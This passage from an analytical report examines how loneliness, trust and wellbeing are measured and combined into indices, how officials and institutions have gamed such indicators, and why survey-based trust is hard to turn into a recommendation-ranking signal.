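The evidence favors treating these as different things. Clustering doesn't have a consistent relationship with mobility. In Cleveland and Columbus, children from low-income families do better in the more clustered neighborhoods, while in Akron and Youngstown, where clustering is generally higher, they do worse. Chetty and colleagues found that clustering and support predict the life expectancy of low-income people better than economic connectedness does. It makes sense that better-off friends would help someone get a better job, and that friends who all know each other would notice when someone is ill.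 Anyone who adopts "social capital" as an objective has to decide which of these outcomes to pursue, because no single measure tracks them all.

### Loneliness and support

None of the network measures records how people feel about their friends. The OECD found almost no correlation between daily contact and loneliness, which makes contact a very poor proxy for these feelings, so researchers ask people about them directly.

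The most common short questionnaire is the three-item UCLA loneliness scale. It asks how often people feel left out, feel isolated from others and lack companionship, without using the word "lonely". Each answer scores 1 for hardly ever, 2 for some of the time or 3 for often, so totals range from 3 to 9. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* reports that the short scale correlates at 0.82 with the original 20-item version, so it loses fairly little information.

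Researchers need a cut-off to turn the total into a share of lonely people, and they don't agree on one. *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which uses data from a Canadian study of aging, counts people as lonely if they score 5 or more. *Urinary incontinence, mental health and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults in Ireland* uses a cut-off of 4. Someone who sometimes feels left out, but hardly ever feels isolated or short of company, scores 4 and would be counted as lonely only under the Irish cut-off.

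Official surveys mostly measure loneliness with a single question about the past four weeks. In its 2025 report on social connection, the OECD found that 6% of people across 25 member countries had felt lonely most or all of the time. About 10% had nobody to count on in times of need, and 8% of people in 22 European countries had no close friends. Only 4% were dissatisfied with their relationships.

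These percentages depend heavily on how the survey reaches people. In 2022 the European Commission ran two loneliness surveys in France. One used an online consumer panel and found that 15% of people were lonely. The other used a random sample, with telephone interviews for people who couldn't respond online, and found 8%. That gap is nearly as wide as the range between OECD countries. If a company compared its users' answers in an app with a national statistic, its users could appear much more or less lonely than the population entirely because of the survey method.

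Trends within a single survey are safer to interpret. Daily meetings with friends and family fell in 21 European countries between 2006 and 2022, while remote contact rose. The OECD found that feelings of support and satisfaction declined slightly, and only between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. Young people had the largest increase in loneliness. But the data are incomplete, and fewer than 40% of national surveys include a question about loneliness, according to the OECD's *An overview of what social connections are*. The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* reports that a WHO commission has called for a global Social Connection Index.

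Support scales measure what people feel their relationships provide. On the Multidimensional Scale of Perceived Social Support, people rate twelve statements about family, friends and a "special person" from 1 to 7, giving a total between 12 and 84. One statement is "I can talk about my problems with my friends", as quoted in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Multidimensional Scale of Perceived Social Support*. When people answered again two to three months later, their totals correlated at 0.85, according to *Anxiety, depression, stress, fear and social support during COVID-19 pandemic*. Answers to the single trust question correlated at about 0.44 after seven months. The longer gap accounts for some of the difference, but a twelve-item scale is a much better candidate for following one person over time.

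The availability of support also varies by type. In the United States, over 60% of people always have someone to help if they are ill, but only 39% always have someone who would lend them money. The scale also measures perceived support, which may differ from the help people would get in an emergency. The UCLA question about companionship doesn't specify whose companionship counts, so a user who had started to think of a chatbot as company could score as less lonely without having made any friends.

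### Composite indices

An index of community wellbeing has to combine data on social capital and relational health with data on income, health and safety, all of which come in different units. The OECD's *Better Life Index*, launched in 2011 and revised in 2025, is an example of the usual way to do this.

First, the designers choose what to include. The OECD uses 24 indicators in 11 dimensions, such as work and job quality. Then they put the indicators on a common scale, a step called normalizing. The OECD gives the worst country 0 and the best country 1, and places the rest in between:

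score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If employment rates ranged from 55% to 85%, a country at 70% would score 0.5. For something bad, such as homicide, the OECD subtracts the score from 1.

Visitors to the website then rate each dimension from 0 to 10, and the site divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings to get that dimension's weight. If someone gives one dimension a 10 and the other ten a 5 each, the ratings sum to 60, so the first dimension has a weight of 10/60, or 16.7%, and each of the others has 8.3%. Finally, the site averages the indicators within each dimension, multiplies each average by the dimension's weight, and adds the results.

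Scoring countries against the best and worst can make small differences look large. Kasparian and Rolland (2012), in *OECD's "Better life index"*, point out that Mexico scored 0 for leisure time in the 2011 version because its people had about two hours a week less than those in the best countries. Such scores are also poor at showing progress, because none of them would change if every country improved by the same amount.

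For Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index, interviewers ask thousands of people about nine domains of life, including health, time use and "community vitality", which covers safety, giving, family and relations with neighbors. Each of the 33 indicators has a sufficiency cut-off, which for income is 1.5 times the poverty line. Anything above the cut-off adds nothing to the score, so extra income can't make up for a lack of sleep. People count as happy if they have enough in at least 66% of the indicators, by weight. Ura, Alkire and colleagues (2012), in *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index*, set this threshold below 100% because people can live well in different ways. For example, an atheist doesn't need to meditate to live well.

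The index is the share of people who are happy, plus the share who aren't yet happy multiplied by their average sufficiency. Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment* gives the calculation for 2022:

0.4808 + (0.5192 × 0.5789) = 0.781

That was up from 0.743 in 2010, according to OPHI's *Beyond GDP* (2023), from the Oxford research center that helped with the study.

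The formula scores each happy person as 1 and everyone else by their sufficiency share. Raising someone from 64% to 66% takes them over the happiness threshold and adds 0.36 to the total before averaging. Raising someone from 30% to 50% adds only 0.20, and improving the life of someone already at 70% adds nothing. This is harmless when the index only describes the country, but using it as an objective would direct most of the effort to people just below the threshold, who are not those most in need.

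### Who sets the weights

Suppose town A scores 80 on trust and 40 on volunteering, and town B scores 50 and 70. Their totals depend on how much trust counts:

| Weight on trust | Weight on volunteering | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 56 | 62 |
| 50% | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| 60% | 40% | 64 | 58 |

The two towns tie when the weights are equal, and a small change in the weights puts one ahead even though nothing about the towns has changed. Similarly, a company comparing two versions of a product can set the weights after seeing the scores to justify the version it already preferred.

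Equal weights don't settle the matter either, because normalizing the scores can change the balance between measures even when the weights stay the same. Suppose A and B tie on these percentage scores when both measures range from 0 to 100 across the country's towns. Volunteering then falls in the town with the most volunteers, leaving 80 as the highest score in the country. After rescaling, A's volunteering score of 40 becomes 0.5 and B's 70 becomes 0.875, while their trust scores stay at 0.8 and 0.5. B now leads by 0.69 to 0.65, although only a third town's volunteering changed.

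Weights decide a ranking when the places compared have different strengths, as the two towns do, and as places in much of America do on economic connectedness and clustering. Weights matter less when some places do better than others on nearly everything, as some countries did in the 2011 Better Life Index. Kasparian and Rolland tried 430 million random sets of weights on that index. With the right weights, 16 of the 34 countries could come first, but Canada, Australia or Sweden did so 96% of the time. For about half of all pairs of countries, no choice of weights could reverse the order.

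Ura and colleagues consulted national leaders and rural communities and tested many versions of the weights for Bhutan's index, but they still call their final choice "arbitrary". The nine domains count equally. Within them, they gave less weight to questions that they thought people might interpret differently or answer less candidly to an interviewer, including those about family and community relations. The indicator for community relationships, which covers belonging and trust in neighbors, therefore makes up 2.2% of the index, instead of the 2.8% it would have if its domain were split equally. Sleep makes up 5.6% because its domain has only one other indicator, while community relationships shares its domain with three. These weights are not unreasonable for a national statistic, but a system that optimized the index would have less incentive to improve relationships between neighbors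 than to improve sleep, mostly because of how many indicators the designers put in each domain.

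## How people and institutions have gamed such indicators

Gaming an indicator means raising it in ways that don't improve what it is supposed to track. A company does this when it picks the weights of an index after seeing the scores. People have also told respondents what to say, kept unhappy respondents out of the survey, redefined what the indicator covers, altered the published number, and changed their behavior only to raise the score. Most documented cases involve satisfaction, safety or reputation. People seem to have rarely gamed the standard trust question, probably because few officials or managers have ever been judged on the results.

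### Coaching the answers

In Britain's National Student Survey, students rate their courses, and university league tables use the results. In a 2008 talk that someone recorded, a psychology lecturer at Kingston University told students that employers wouldn't want them if Kingston came bottom. *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options* (Newman, 2008) reports that the lecturer advised anyone who thought something deserved a four out of five to give it a five, "because that's what everybody else is doing". Kingston University's *Statement in response to National Student Survey complaint* (2008) called this an isolated incident. But Newman also reports that London Metropolitan University's business school had told staff to show students a slide saying that their answers would affect the reputation of their award.

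The lecturer's argument had some force, since a low ranking might well have hurt the students. The survey's weakness is that the people rating the course stand to gain from a good rating. If every department adds a point, the ranking stays the same, but a department whose students answer honestly while the others add a point falls to the bottom.

Times Higher Education's *NSS manipulation claims 'raise questions' about data reliability* (2016) reports that the funding council in charge of the survey had investigated 30 allegations of improper influence over seven years, 18 of them made since 2014. In six cases, staff were suspected of helping to fill in responses. Of the 27 investigations it had finished, the council told universities to take specific action in 17, found too little evidence in six, and withheld a course's results as unreliable in four.

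As the council pointed out, these were a handful of cases in a survey of hundreds of thousands of students. But the council only heard about coaching if someone complained, and it usually asked the accused university to investigate itself. A less direct sign of trouble was that the share of online respondents who gave the same answer to every question, usually a positive one, rose from 1% in 2005 to 6.1% in 2014. Heavy promotion by universities might explain the rise, but so might bored students clicking through the form. The Office for Students' *NSS 2026 procedures for investigating allegations of inappropriate influence* describes the regulator's current process for handling complaints.

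Officials in China have coached respondents on a larger scale. The online magazine ChinaFile reports that party and state bodies there commission opinion polls that work as performance reviews. In late 2021, pollsters working for the Ministry of Public Security phoned more than 200,000 people and asked, among other things, whether they were satisfied with local anti-drug work.

In October 2016, a neighborhood office in the city of Ankang sent a sheet to about 40,000 parents through their children's schools. Huang (2016), a reporter for the *Beijing Youth Daily*, found that it listed four questions that pollsters might ask, with answers. The answer to "Is the place where you live safe?" was "safe". The sheet also told parents that outside investment in the area depended on what they said. Parents had to sign and return a slip with their child's name and class. An official said that the answers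 were only for reference, and that without them some residents wouldn't know what the survey was about.

Other officials have offered money. One notice promised residents 100 to 300 yuan for recording themselves giving answers such as "satisfied" or "safe", and the authorities later disciplined six local officials over it.

The scores in these surveys are often so high that tiny differences decide the ranking. Ganchahe township (2020) noted in a work plan that its county's score of 98% for residents' sense of safety was below the provincial average. An official elsewhere complained that the difference between 96.1% and 96.3% could put two places far apart in the rankings. Pollsters would need about 70,000 respondents in each place to detect a real gap of that size, so with ordinary samples the order is mostly luck. Giving residents an answer sheet is therefore very likely to improve an official's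 rank, even where better policing may not. In 2017, the construction and transport bureau of Guancheng district in Zhengzhou set a target for 90% of its own employees to feel safe.

This kind of coaching is illegal in China. The rules for a 2026 survey of public services by China's National Bureau of Statistics (2025) quote a law that forbids officials to tell respondents to give false data, or even to hint that they should. But the law is hard to enforce against an official who says the answers are only for reference.

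### Ratings that drift upward

Scores can also inflate without any coaching. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Sellers may have improved, which could explain some of the increase. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), estimated that in one marketplace at least 35–45% of the increase came from raters applying lower standards.

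Suppose most sellers on a site average 4.5 stars. A buyer who found the service acceptable might once have given a 4, but customers will now read a 4 as a warning. She doesn't want the seller to lose work, so she gives a 5. If enough buyers do the same, the average rises to 4.7, and then 4.5 starts to look bad too. Filippas and colleagues point out that ratings are useful only because they can harm a seller, which also makes people reluctant to give low ones.

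One marketplace introduced a feedback system that was private at first, and raters were candid. When the marketplace suddenly made the feedback public, scores began to inflate. This is unusually good evidence because the site and the kind of transaction stayed the same while the consequences of a low score changed. Something similar could easily happen to a measure of trust. If a property website published trust scores for each neighborhood, homeowners would have a reason to rate their neighbors generously, since a low score might reduce the value of their homes.

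### Leaving people out

Officials can raise a survey score without any false answers if they control who responds. They can also coach respondents. Guo, a Chinese blogger, retells a report from the *Nanjing Morning News* about a provincial survey of living standards in Shiqiao, a town in Nanjing. Villagers received a booklet of sixteen questions and answers, which listed the correct level of happiness as "Between 90 and 100" out of 100. Village officials promised 2,000 yuan to anyone who was called and gave the right answers.

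On the day of the survey, many home telephones stopped working. More than 100 people went to complain, and most of those affected were poor or had argued with the officials. Their phones came back in the afternoon, just after the survey ended.

This account is secondhand, but it has some support. China Digital Times' *How Local Officials in Jiangsu Manipulate "Well-off Society" Survey Results* translates an answer sheet from Gaochun, a county also under Nanjing. The sheet gives the same minimum income, 8,000 yuan, that Guo quotes from the Shiqiao booklet. It also lists approved answers about housing, roads and air quality, with an instruction to residents to answer other questions, such as their age, truthfully.

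Cutting off a few phones can have a large effect on a satisfaction survey. Suppose 20% of households are poor or on bad terms with officials, and half of them would say they were satisfied, compared with 90% of everyone else. A survey that could reach every household would find 82% satisfied (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90%). Cutting off the phones of that 20% would raise the result to 90%, even though everyone surveyed answered sincerely.

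An app that surveys its current users has the same problem without anyone planning it. The people who disliked the app most have already left, so a change that drives away lonely users could make the average user look less lonely.

### Changing the definition or the published number

The best-documented case of tampering after data collection comes from outside the field. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company there. It used a composite index built much like a wellbeing index, and governments cared about their rank.

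In the days before the 2018 edition of the index came out, China was set to fall from 78th place to 85th. *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* relays the findings of an investigation into efforts to raise China's rank. One idea was to include data from Hong Kong in China's scores. Each figure would still have been accurate, but "China" would have meant something different than it had the year before. When that plan failed, staff changed the data for three parts of the index (starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes), and China stayed at 78th.

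Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that the Bank later moved China to 85th. It also corrected the 2020 edition, which had wrongly ranked Saudi Arabia as the most improved country and left Azerbaijan out of the ten biggest improvers.

Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) investigated the World Bank's Doing Business data for its board. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, they alleged that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, became directly involved in raising China's rank. Georgieva said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role.

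The manipulation came to light because staff complained internally about pressure from management. Outside readers could not have detected it from the published scores, which were plausible. The World Bank paused the report in 2020 and later dropped it. According to Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings*, an independent panel had advised the Bank seven years earlier to get rid of the rankings, and the Bank had refused. A table of the underlying data would have been less tempting to alter, because no government would have been watching for a fall in its rank.

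### Changing the behavior the indicator counts

Sometimes people change what they do because of the score, even though everyone answers honestly and nobody tampers with the data. *Harvesting Ratings* analyzes how new sellers offer large discounts to collect good ratings. Buyers honestly rate the bargain highly, but later customers see the same ratings and pay full price. Good newcomers then find it harder to build a reputation, and some may not enter the market. One remedy the paper suggests is to account for the price paid when displaying ratings.

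Some measures of social capital would be easy to raise without falsifying any data, including the volunteering rate that Chetty and colleagues took from Facebook groups. If Facebook recommended a volunteering group to every new user, the rate would climb as people joined, but the number of people volunteering might not change. This kind of gaming is difficult to catch because the groups and memberships would be real, so an auditor looking for false data wouldn't find any.

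### When people are afraid to answer

People who fear the consequences of an honest answer may give a false one even without coaching. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. It matters most for measures of trust in institutions, because in some countries it is risky to say that you distrust the government, whereas few people are afraid to say that they distrust strangers.

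Researchers use list experiments to estimate how many people hide their opinions in surveys. They split respondents into two groups at random. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the central government". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell what any one person thinks of the government. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.6 means about 60% agree with the sensitive one. If 90% agree when an interviewer asks them directly, around 30% of people are probably hiding their opinion.

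Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, used list experiments in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 16 to 22 percentage points. Self-censorship was most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* found a larger gap, with support for the Communist Party above 90% in direct questions and between 50% and 70% in list experiments. Even the lower figures may be too high, because some respondents may not trust list experiments either.

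The estimates vary widely. *Making the List* compares three earlier experiments on trust in China's central government or national leaders. Two used online samples and found that the share of people who were distrustful was 25 and 28 percentage points higher than direct questions suggested. The third, by the political scientist Wenfang Tang, was part of a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13 and found a gap of only 4 points.

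There are reasons to doubt both kinds of result. In face-to-face interviews, some respondents count the statements on their fingers in front of the interviewer, which defeats the purpose of the list. Some of Tang's harmless statements were also about things others could check, such as attending a sports match every week. Online survey respondents, however, tend to be younger and more urban than the country as a whole, and Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship in those groups, so the national figure could be well below 25 points. List experiments are also imprecise, because the harmless statements add variation. With 1,000 people in each group, a typical margin of error might be 8 points.

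*In Search of Self-Censorship* casts more doubt on the role of fear in general. It found that in many authoritarian countries, people skip questions about their government no more often than people in democracies do, which suggests they don't find the questions very sensitive. But this is weak evidence that people are being sincere, because a frightened person might think that refusing to answer looks more suspicious than giving the approved answer. The paper also found more self-censorship in countries where nobody can compete in elections for the top office, such as China.

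A constant amount of falsification would do little harm to a trend, but the amount changes as people become more or less afraid. Suppose 70% of people really trust the government and a third of the rest pretend to, so surveys show 80%. The government then cracks down on its critics. Real trust falls to 60%, but three-quarters of the rest now pretend, so surveys show 90%. The crackdown would improve the score of an AI system set to raise measured trust in government.

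### Social credit pilots

Some Chinese cities have piloted social credit scores that rise when residents do things the authorities approve of, such as volunteering, and fall when they break rules. These scores, which writers on trust indicators sometimes bring up, measure how trustworthy officials consider each resident, not whether residents trust one another. Scores could rise while trust among residents fell, for example if people gained points by reporting their neighbors. Attaching rewards to the scores also gives residents a reason to do whatever earns points, much as new sellers offer discounts to get ratings.

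### Frey and Stutzer's objection

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer have long argued that governments shouldn't try to maximize happiness as measured by surveys. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008), they accept that much better measurement makes the idea tempting, but their objection is mostly about politics. In *The use of happiness research for public policy* (2012), they criticize researchers for writing as if a "benevolent dictator" would apply their results. Real governments have their own interests, including looking successful.

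People have little reason to lie in an ordinary happiness survey, because nothing depends on their answers. Once a government announces that the national happiness index is its goal, officials have a reason to manipulate the index and citizens have a reason to answer strategically. A resident who wants more money for her region might say she is miserable, and a supporter of the governing party might say that life has never been better. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, therefore conclude that the index can't be trusted once it becomes a policy goal. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, makes the same points about officials and citizens. He and Frey would rather use happiness research to help people choose better institutions.

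The cases above strongly support the part about officials, but the part about citizens is less convincing. In a national survey of several thousand people, one person's answer hardly changes the result, so respondents have little to gain from planning their answers. In Kingston and in Jiangsu, someone in authority had to organize the false answers. People may still use a survey to express support for a party or anger at it, since they lose nothing by doing so.

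In defense of wellbeing policy, the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven argues that governments control many things that correlate with happiness, including the rule of law, civil rights and tolerance of minorities, so they can promote happiness much as they promote public health. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Frey and Stutzer's doubt that the official index would stay honest while governments did this. The psychologists Ed Diener and Martin Seligman defend a more modest policy, in which countries publish wellbeing indicators alongside economic ones without treating them as instructions. This avoids most of the objection by giving up the goal of maximizing the index.

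A defender could also point out that governments have the same incentive to manipulate inflation and unemployment figures. Many countries still produce reliable figures because a statistics office controls the data instead of ministers. The same arrangement might work for happiness or trust. That would mean an index does not always become untrustworthy when it becomes a goal, which the history of police confidence in England and Wales also suggests.

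### Indicators that stayed sound

In March 2009 the British government scrapped all but one of its central targets for the police. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, announced that the remaining target was to raise public confidence from 46% to 60%. The question used to measure confidence was badly designed because, as the blog post *Public confidence in the police (part 12,329)* (2010) complained, it asked about the police and the local council together, and about crime and antisocial behavior together. A police force could therefore miss its target because the council was slow to deal with noisy neighbors.

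The target lasted little more than a year. Fleming and McLaughlin (2012), in *Through a different lens*, trace the rise and fall of the policy around it. Russell (2010), in *May ditches police pledges*, reports that Theresa May, the new home secretary, abolished the target in June 2010. She later said, in the *Home Secretary's speech on police bureaucracy*, that she wanted officers "chasing criminals, not chasing targets", and had given them a single objective, to cut crime. That objective isn't obviously harder to game than the old target, which relied on the public's survey answers, because police officers decide which incidents to record as crimes.

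Confidence in the police has since become a government goal again. The Labour Party's election manifesto promised to raise it "to its highest levels". Full Fact's *Is the government on course to raise confidence in the police* (2026) checks that promise against the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which uses a different question from the 2009 target. Confidence in local police peaked at 79% in the year to March 2016. It was 67% in 2025/26, the same as the year before. The survey still shows the government missing its own public goal, so the government probably doesn't control the results, though they could be distorted in other ways.

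The Office for National Statistics, which is independent of ministers, runs the Crime Survey. Such independence helps, but it isn't enough. An outside polling firm, Ipsos MORI, conducted the student survey that the Kingston lecturer interfered with, and a provincial polling center made the calls in Jiangsu. In both places the people under review could reach the respondents before the pollsters did, because a lecturer can talk to a whole class and a village official can visit every house. A police force would find it far harder to coach everyone in its area unnoticed.

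What respondents have to gain or lose also matters. Students wanted their degrees to look good, and parents in Ankang had signed their names. In the online marketplace, raters were honest until their ratings could hurt someone. By contrast, a person answering the trust question in a national survey usually has no stake in the result, and nobody's pay depends on it. Measures of behavior can have the same advantage if people don't know they are being measured. A hotel clerk who doesn't know that a lost wallet is part of an experiment can't fake honesty for the researchers.

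A technology company that adopts a trust or wellbeing score as a target for its own product would have almost none of these protections. It would pick the measure, publish the score, and decide which users see the survey and when. It could also talk to every respondent beforehand, as the lecturer did, because they would already be using the product they were asked to judge.

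## Turning a slow survey measure into a signal an algorithm can use

A ranking program needs a score for every video it might show, but most people never answer a survey, so platforms train a model to predict what each person would have said. This works reasonably well when the question is about a video the person has just watched. It's much less clear that it could work for trust, which changes over years and doesn't depend on any single video.

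### From a survey answer to a ranking score

When YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, presumably because the algorithm stopped favoring videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. YouTube later added satisfaction surveys, in which it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent on the video as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five.

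Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives a fuller account of the same method, which the company uses for short videos. Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and collects thousands of answers a day. Some kinds of people respond less often than others, so Meta gives their answers more weight. If one age group answers half as often as the others, each of its answers counts double. This can only correct for differences that Meta has recorded. If lonely people are less likely to answer and nothing else in their records sets them apart, the weights won't correct for their lower response rate.

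Meta then links each answer to what it has logged about the viewer and the video. It reduces the five-point answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict a yes. The inputs include predictions that the main ranking model already makes about the viewer's behavior, so a few thousand answers can help rank videos for people who have never seen the survey. When the new model labels a video a good match, it is right 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.3% for Meta's previous rule of thumb. Across both good-match and poor-match labels, the new model is wrong more than a quarter of the time. YouTube checks its own model by leaving some survey answers out of the training data and comparing them with the model's predictions.

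Next, the company adds the prediction to the ranking formula. A simple version would be:

score = predicted minutes watched + weight × predicted chance of a high rating

Suppose a viewer would probably watch video A for 8 minutes and has a 30% chance of rating it highly, while for video B the figures are 5 minutes and 80%. An algorithm could score each video by multiplying the chance of a high rating by a weight and adding the expected minutes. With a weight of 4, A ranks first, with 9.2 to B's 8.2. With a weight of 8, B ranks first, with 11.4 to A's 10.4. The survey data doesn't determine the right weight, so someone at the company has to decide how many minutes of viewing a satisfied viewer is worth.

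Staff may also decide that satisfaction shouldn't count at all. Arab News noted concerns that YouTube's use of survey data could trap people in bubbles of misinformation. YouTube accepts that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. For news and information, it has human evaluators judge video quality, trains another model to imitate their judgments, and uses the result to override viewers' ratings.

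The last step is to survey people again to see whether the new formula improved their answers. In a randomized test Meta ran with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. This is good evidence that the pipeline can improve answers to the survey question it was trained on, but it doesn't show that anyone was better off. Engagement also rose by 5.2%, so Meta didn't have to choose between better ratings and more engagement.

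Depending on the question asked, a survey can also end up measuring engagement. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta tested three questions on users of a social media platform in 18 countries. One asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, another whether it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They prefer the third question because it best predicts whether people come back the next day. Answers to it correlated at 0.63 with answers about whether the video was worth the time, so the two overlap, but plenty of people expect to return for videos they don't consider time well spent. A company could truthfully say that it ranks videos using survey feedback while using the survey mainly to predict repeat visits.

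### The tabloid videos

YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos shows how much a result can depend on when it is measured. Goodrow, the YouTube executive, recalled that watch time was down half a percent at three weeks but later recovered. YouTube later reported, without mentioning the dip, that watch time increased by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. The two accounts are compatible if the increase refers to the end of that period, but hard to reconcile if it is an average over the whole period.

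A company that judged the change on a three-week test of watch time would have dropped it. YouTube kept it because its staff thought the videos were bad for viewers. Goodrow believes watch time recovered because people found more satisfying things to watch, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

Such reversals seem to be unusual. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects point the same way. At Netflix, for example, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the experts named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions. Facebook once switched off the parts of its formula that push down clickbait and other low-quality material for a random group of users. These users were more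 active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Someone trying to improve community wellbeing would probably make many changes to content quality, where short tests are least reliable.

### Why trust is harder than satisfaction

Time is the most obvious obstacle. Sigerson and colleagues put the length of a typical experiment at three days to three months. A viewer can judge a video as soon as it ends, but if a recommendation system gradually made people more suspicious of strangers, the team responsible might have changed the system hundreds of times before the effect appeared in a survey.

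Noise is also a problem. Suppose 30% of users say that most people can be trusted, and a company wants to know whether a new ranking formula raises this by one percentage point. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of answers needed in each arm of the test, meaning the group with the new formula and the group with the old one:

people per arm = 16 × variance ÷ (difference to detect)²

For a yes-or-no question, the variance is the share who say yes multiplied by the share who say no, which here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The difference is 0.01, so the company needs 16 × 0.21 ÷ 0.01², or 33,600 people per arm.

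The 16 comes from requiring both statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A measured difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, random variation would push the measured one below the threshold half the time. The true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger to be detected 80% of the time. The variance of the difference between two groups' averages is twice the variance of one group's average, which gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 16.

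The 33,600 people are respondents, so if 2% of users answer the survey, each arm needs 1.68 million users. Asking everyone the question before the test as well, and adjusting for that first answer, would cut the requirement by only about a fifth, to roughly 27,000 respondents, because people's answers are unstable (two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.44). A large platform could still run a test of this size for an important decision, but a small one couldn't.

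A trust score describes a population, but a ranking formula has to compare posts for one person, and a bigger sample won't fix this more basic mismatch. Someone who says that most people can be trusted isn't rating a particular post, as they would be if they gave a video five stars. A company could still train a model to predict trusting answers from its logs, but much of what the model learned would be facts about the user, such as age or education. These add the same amount to every post's score, so they don't change the order. The rest would mostly reflect what trusting people already like. If they watch gardening videos, the program would show everyone more of them, with no reason to think that this makes anybody more trusting.

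Finally, users who get a new formula affect the users they are compared with. Suppose the formula makes people kinder to strangers, which raises trust by two points among those who have it and by one point in the comparison group, whom they talk to. The test will show a gain of one point, half the real effect on those who have the formula. If trust rose equally in both groups, the test would show no effect.

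The usual remedy is to give the new formula to everyone in some towns and to nobody in others. This reduces the spillover but requires far more people, because residents of the same town tend to give similar answers. If 2% of the variation in trust is between towns and the company surveys 500 people in each, the sample must be about 11 times larger (1 + 499 × 0.02). Each arm would need roughly 370,000 answers from about 740 towns.

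### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers often need results before they can know how long patients live, so they use an earlier measure, such as tumor size, called a surrogate outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into a single prediction of the long-term result. This method seems well suited to an outcome as slow as trust.

The method uses two sets of data. One comes from an experiment with only short-term results. The other doesn't include the experiment, but it follows people long enough to record both the short-term measures and the final outcome. Researchers use the second set to learn how the short-term measures predict the outcome, then use that relationship to predict the outcome in the experiment.

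A platform might find in its records that each additional weekly conversation with a stranger is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of giving the trusting answer two years later, and each local group a person joins with a 2 point higher chance. If a new formula adds 0.4 weekly conversations and 0.1 groups per person, the platform can estimate within weeks, instead of years, that the effect on trust will be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 points.

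Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside and used the other three sites to learn how the first six quarters of employment, earnings and benefits predicted later employment. The prediction for Riverside came close to the program's actual effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of the estimate based on the long-term results.

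This result is encouraging, but the surrogates used to predict later employment included early employment. Sigerson and colleagues' experts also found that the short-run version of a long-run measure is often hard to improve on as a surrogate. For trust, the equivalent would be a trust survey a few weeks into the test, and the company would again need tens of thousands of answers.

With more distant surrogates, the method relies on strong assumptions. The experiment must be a fair comparison, which random assignment ensures. The whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogates, and no hidden cause can influence both the surrogates and the outcome. The relationship between surrogates and outcome must also be the same in the experiment as in the older data.

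The platform's estimate could easily fail on all but the first of these. People who already trust strangers may start more conversations with them, in which case adding conversations wouldn't raise trust. A team told to increase conversations might also find that insulting posts attract the most replies. Promoting them would raise the number of conversations and the predicted level of trust, while actual trust might fall. The old relationship between conversations and trust no longer applies because the conversations with strangers in the old data were mostly ones people chose to have, and the new formula produces a different kind.

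In a similar example from Athey and colleagues, clicks predict purchases when an advertisement is informative but not when it is clickbait. They suggest adding another surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website, which clickbait is less likely to increase. That should reduce the error without removing it. One of Sigerson and colleagues' experts described how a company might learn that people who are active on day 7 are also active on day 60, then start sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would go up, but it would no longer predict much about day 60.

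In the worst case, the surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the surrogate paradox. A company might not notice this. Athey and colleagues prove that with only these two sets of data, no test can show whether the assumptions hold. Permanent changes to a product are particularly hard to evaluate, because a new ranking formula keeps affecting people after the test ends, in ways that the first few weeks may not reflect.

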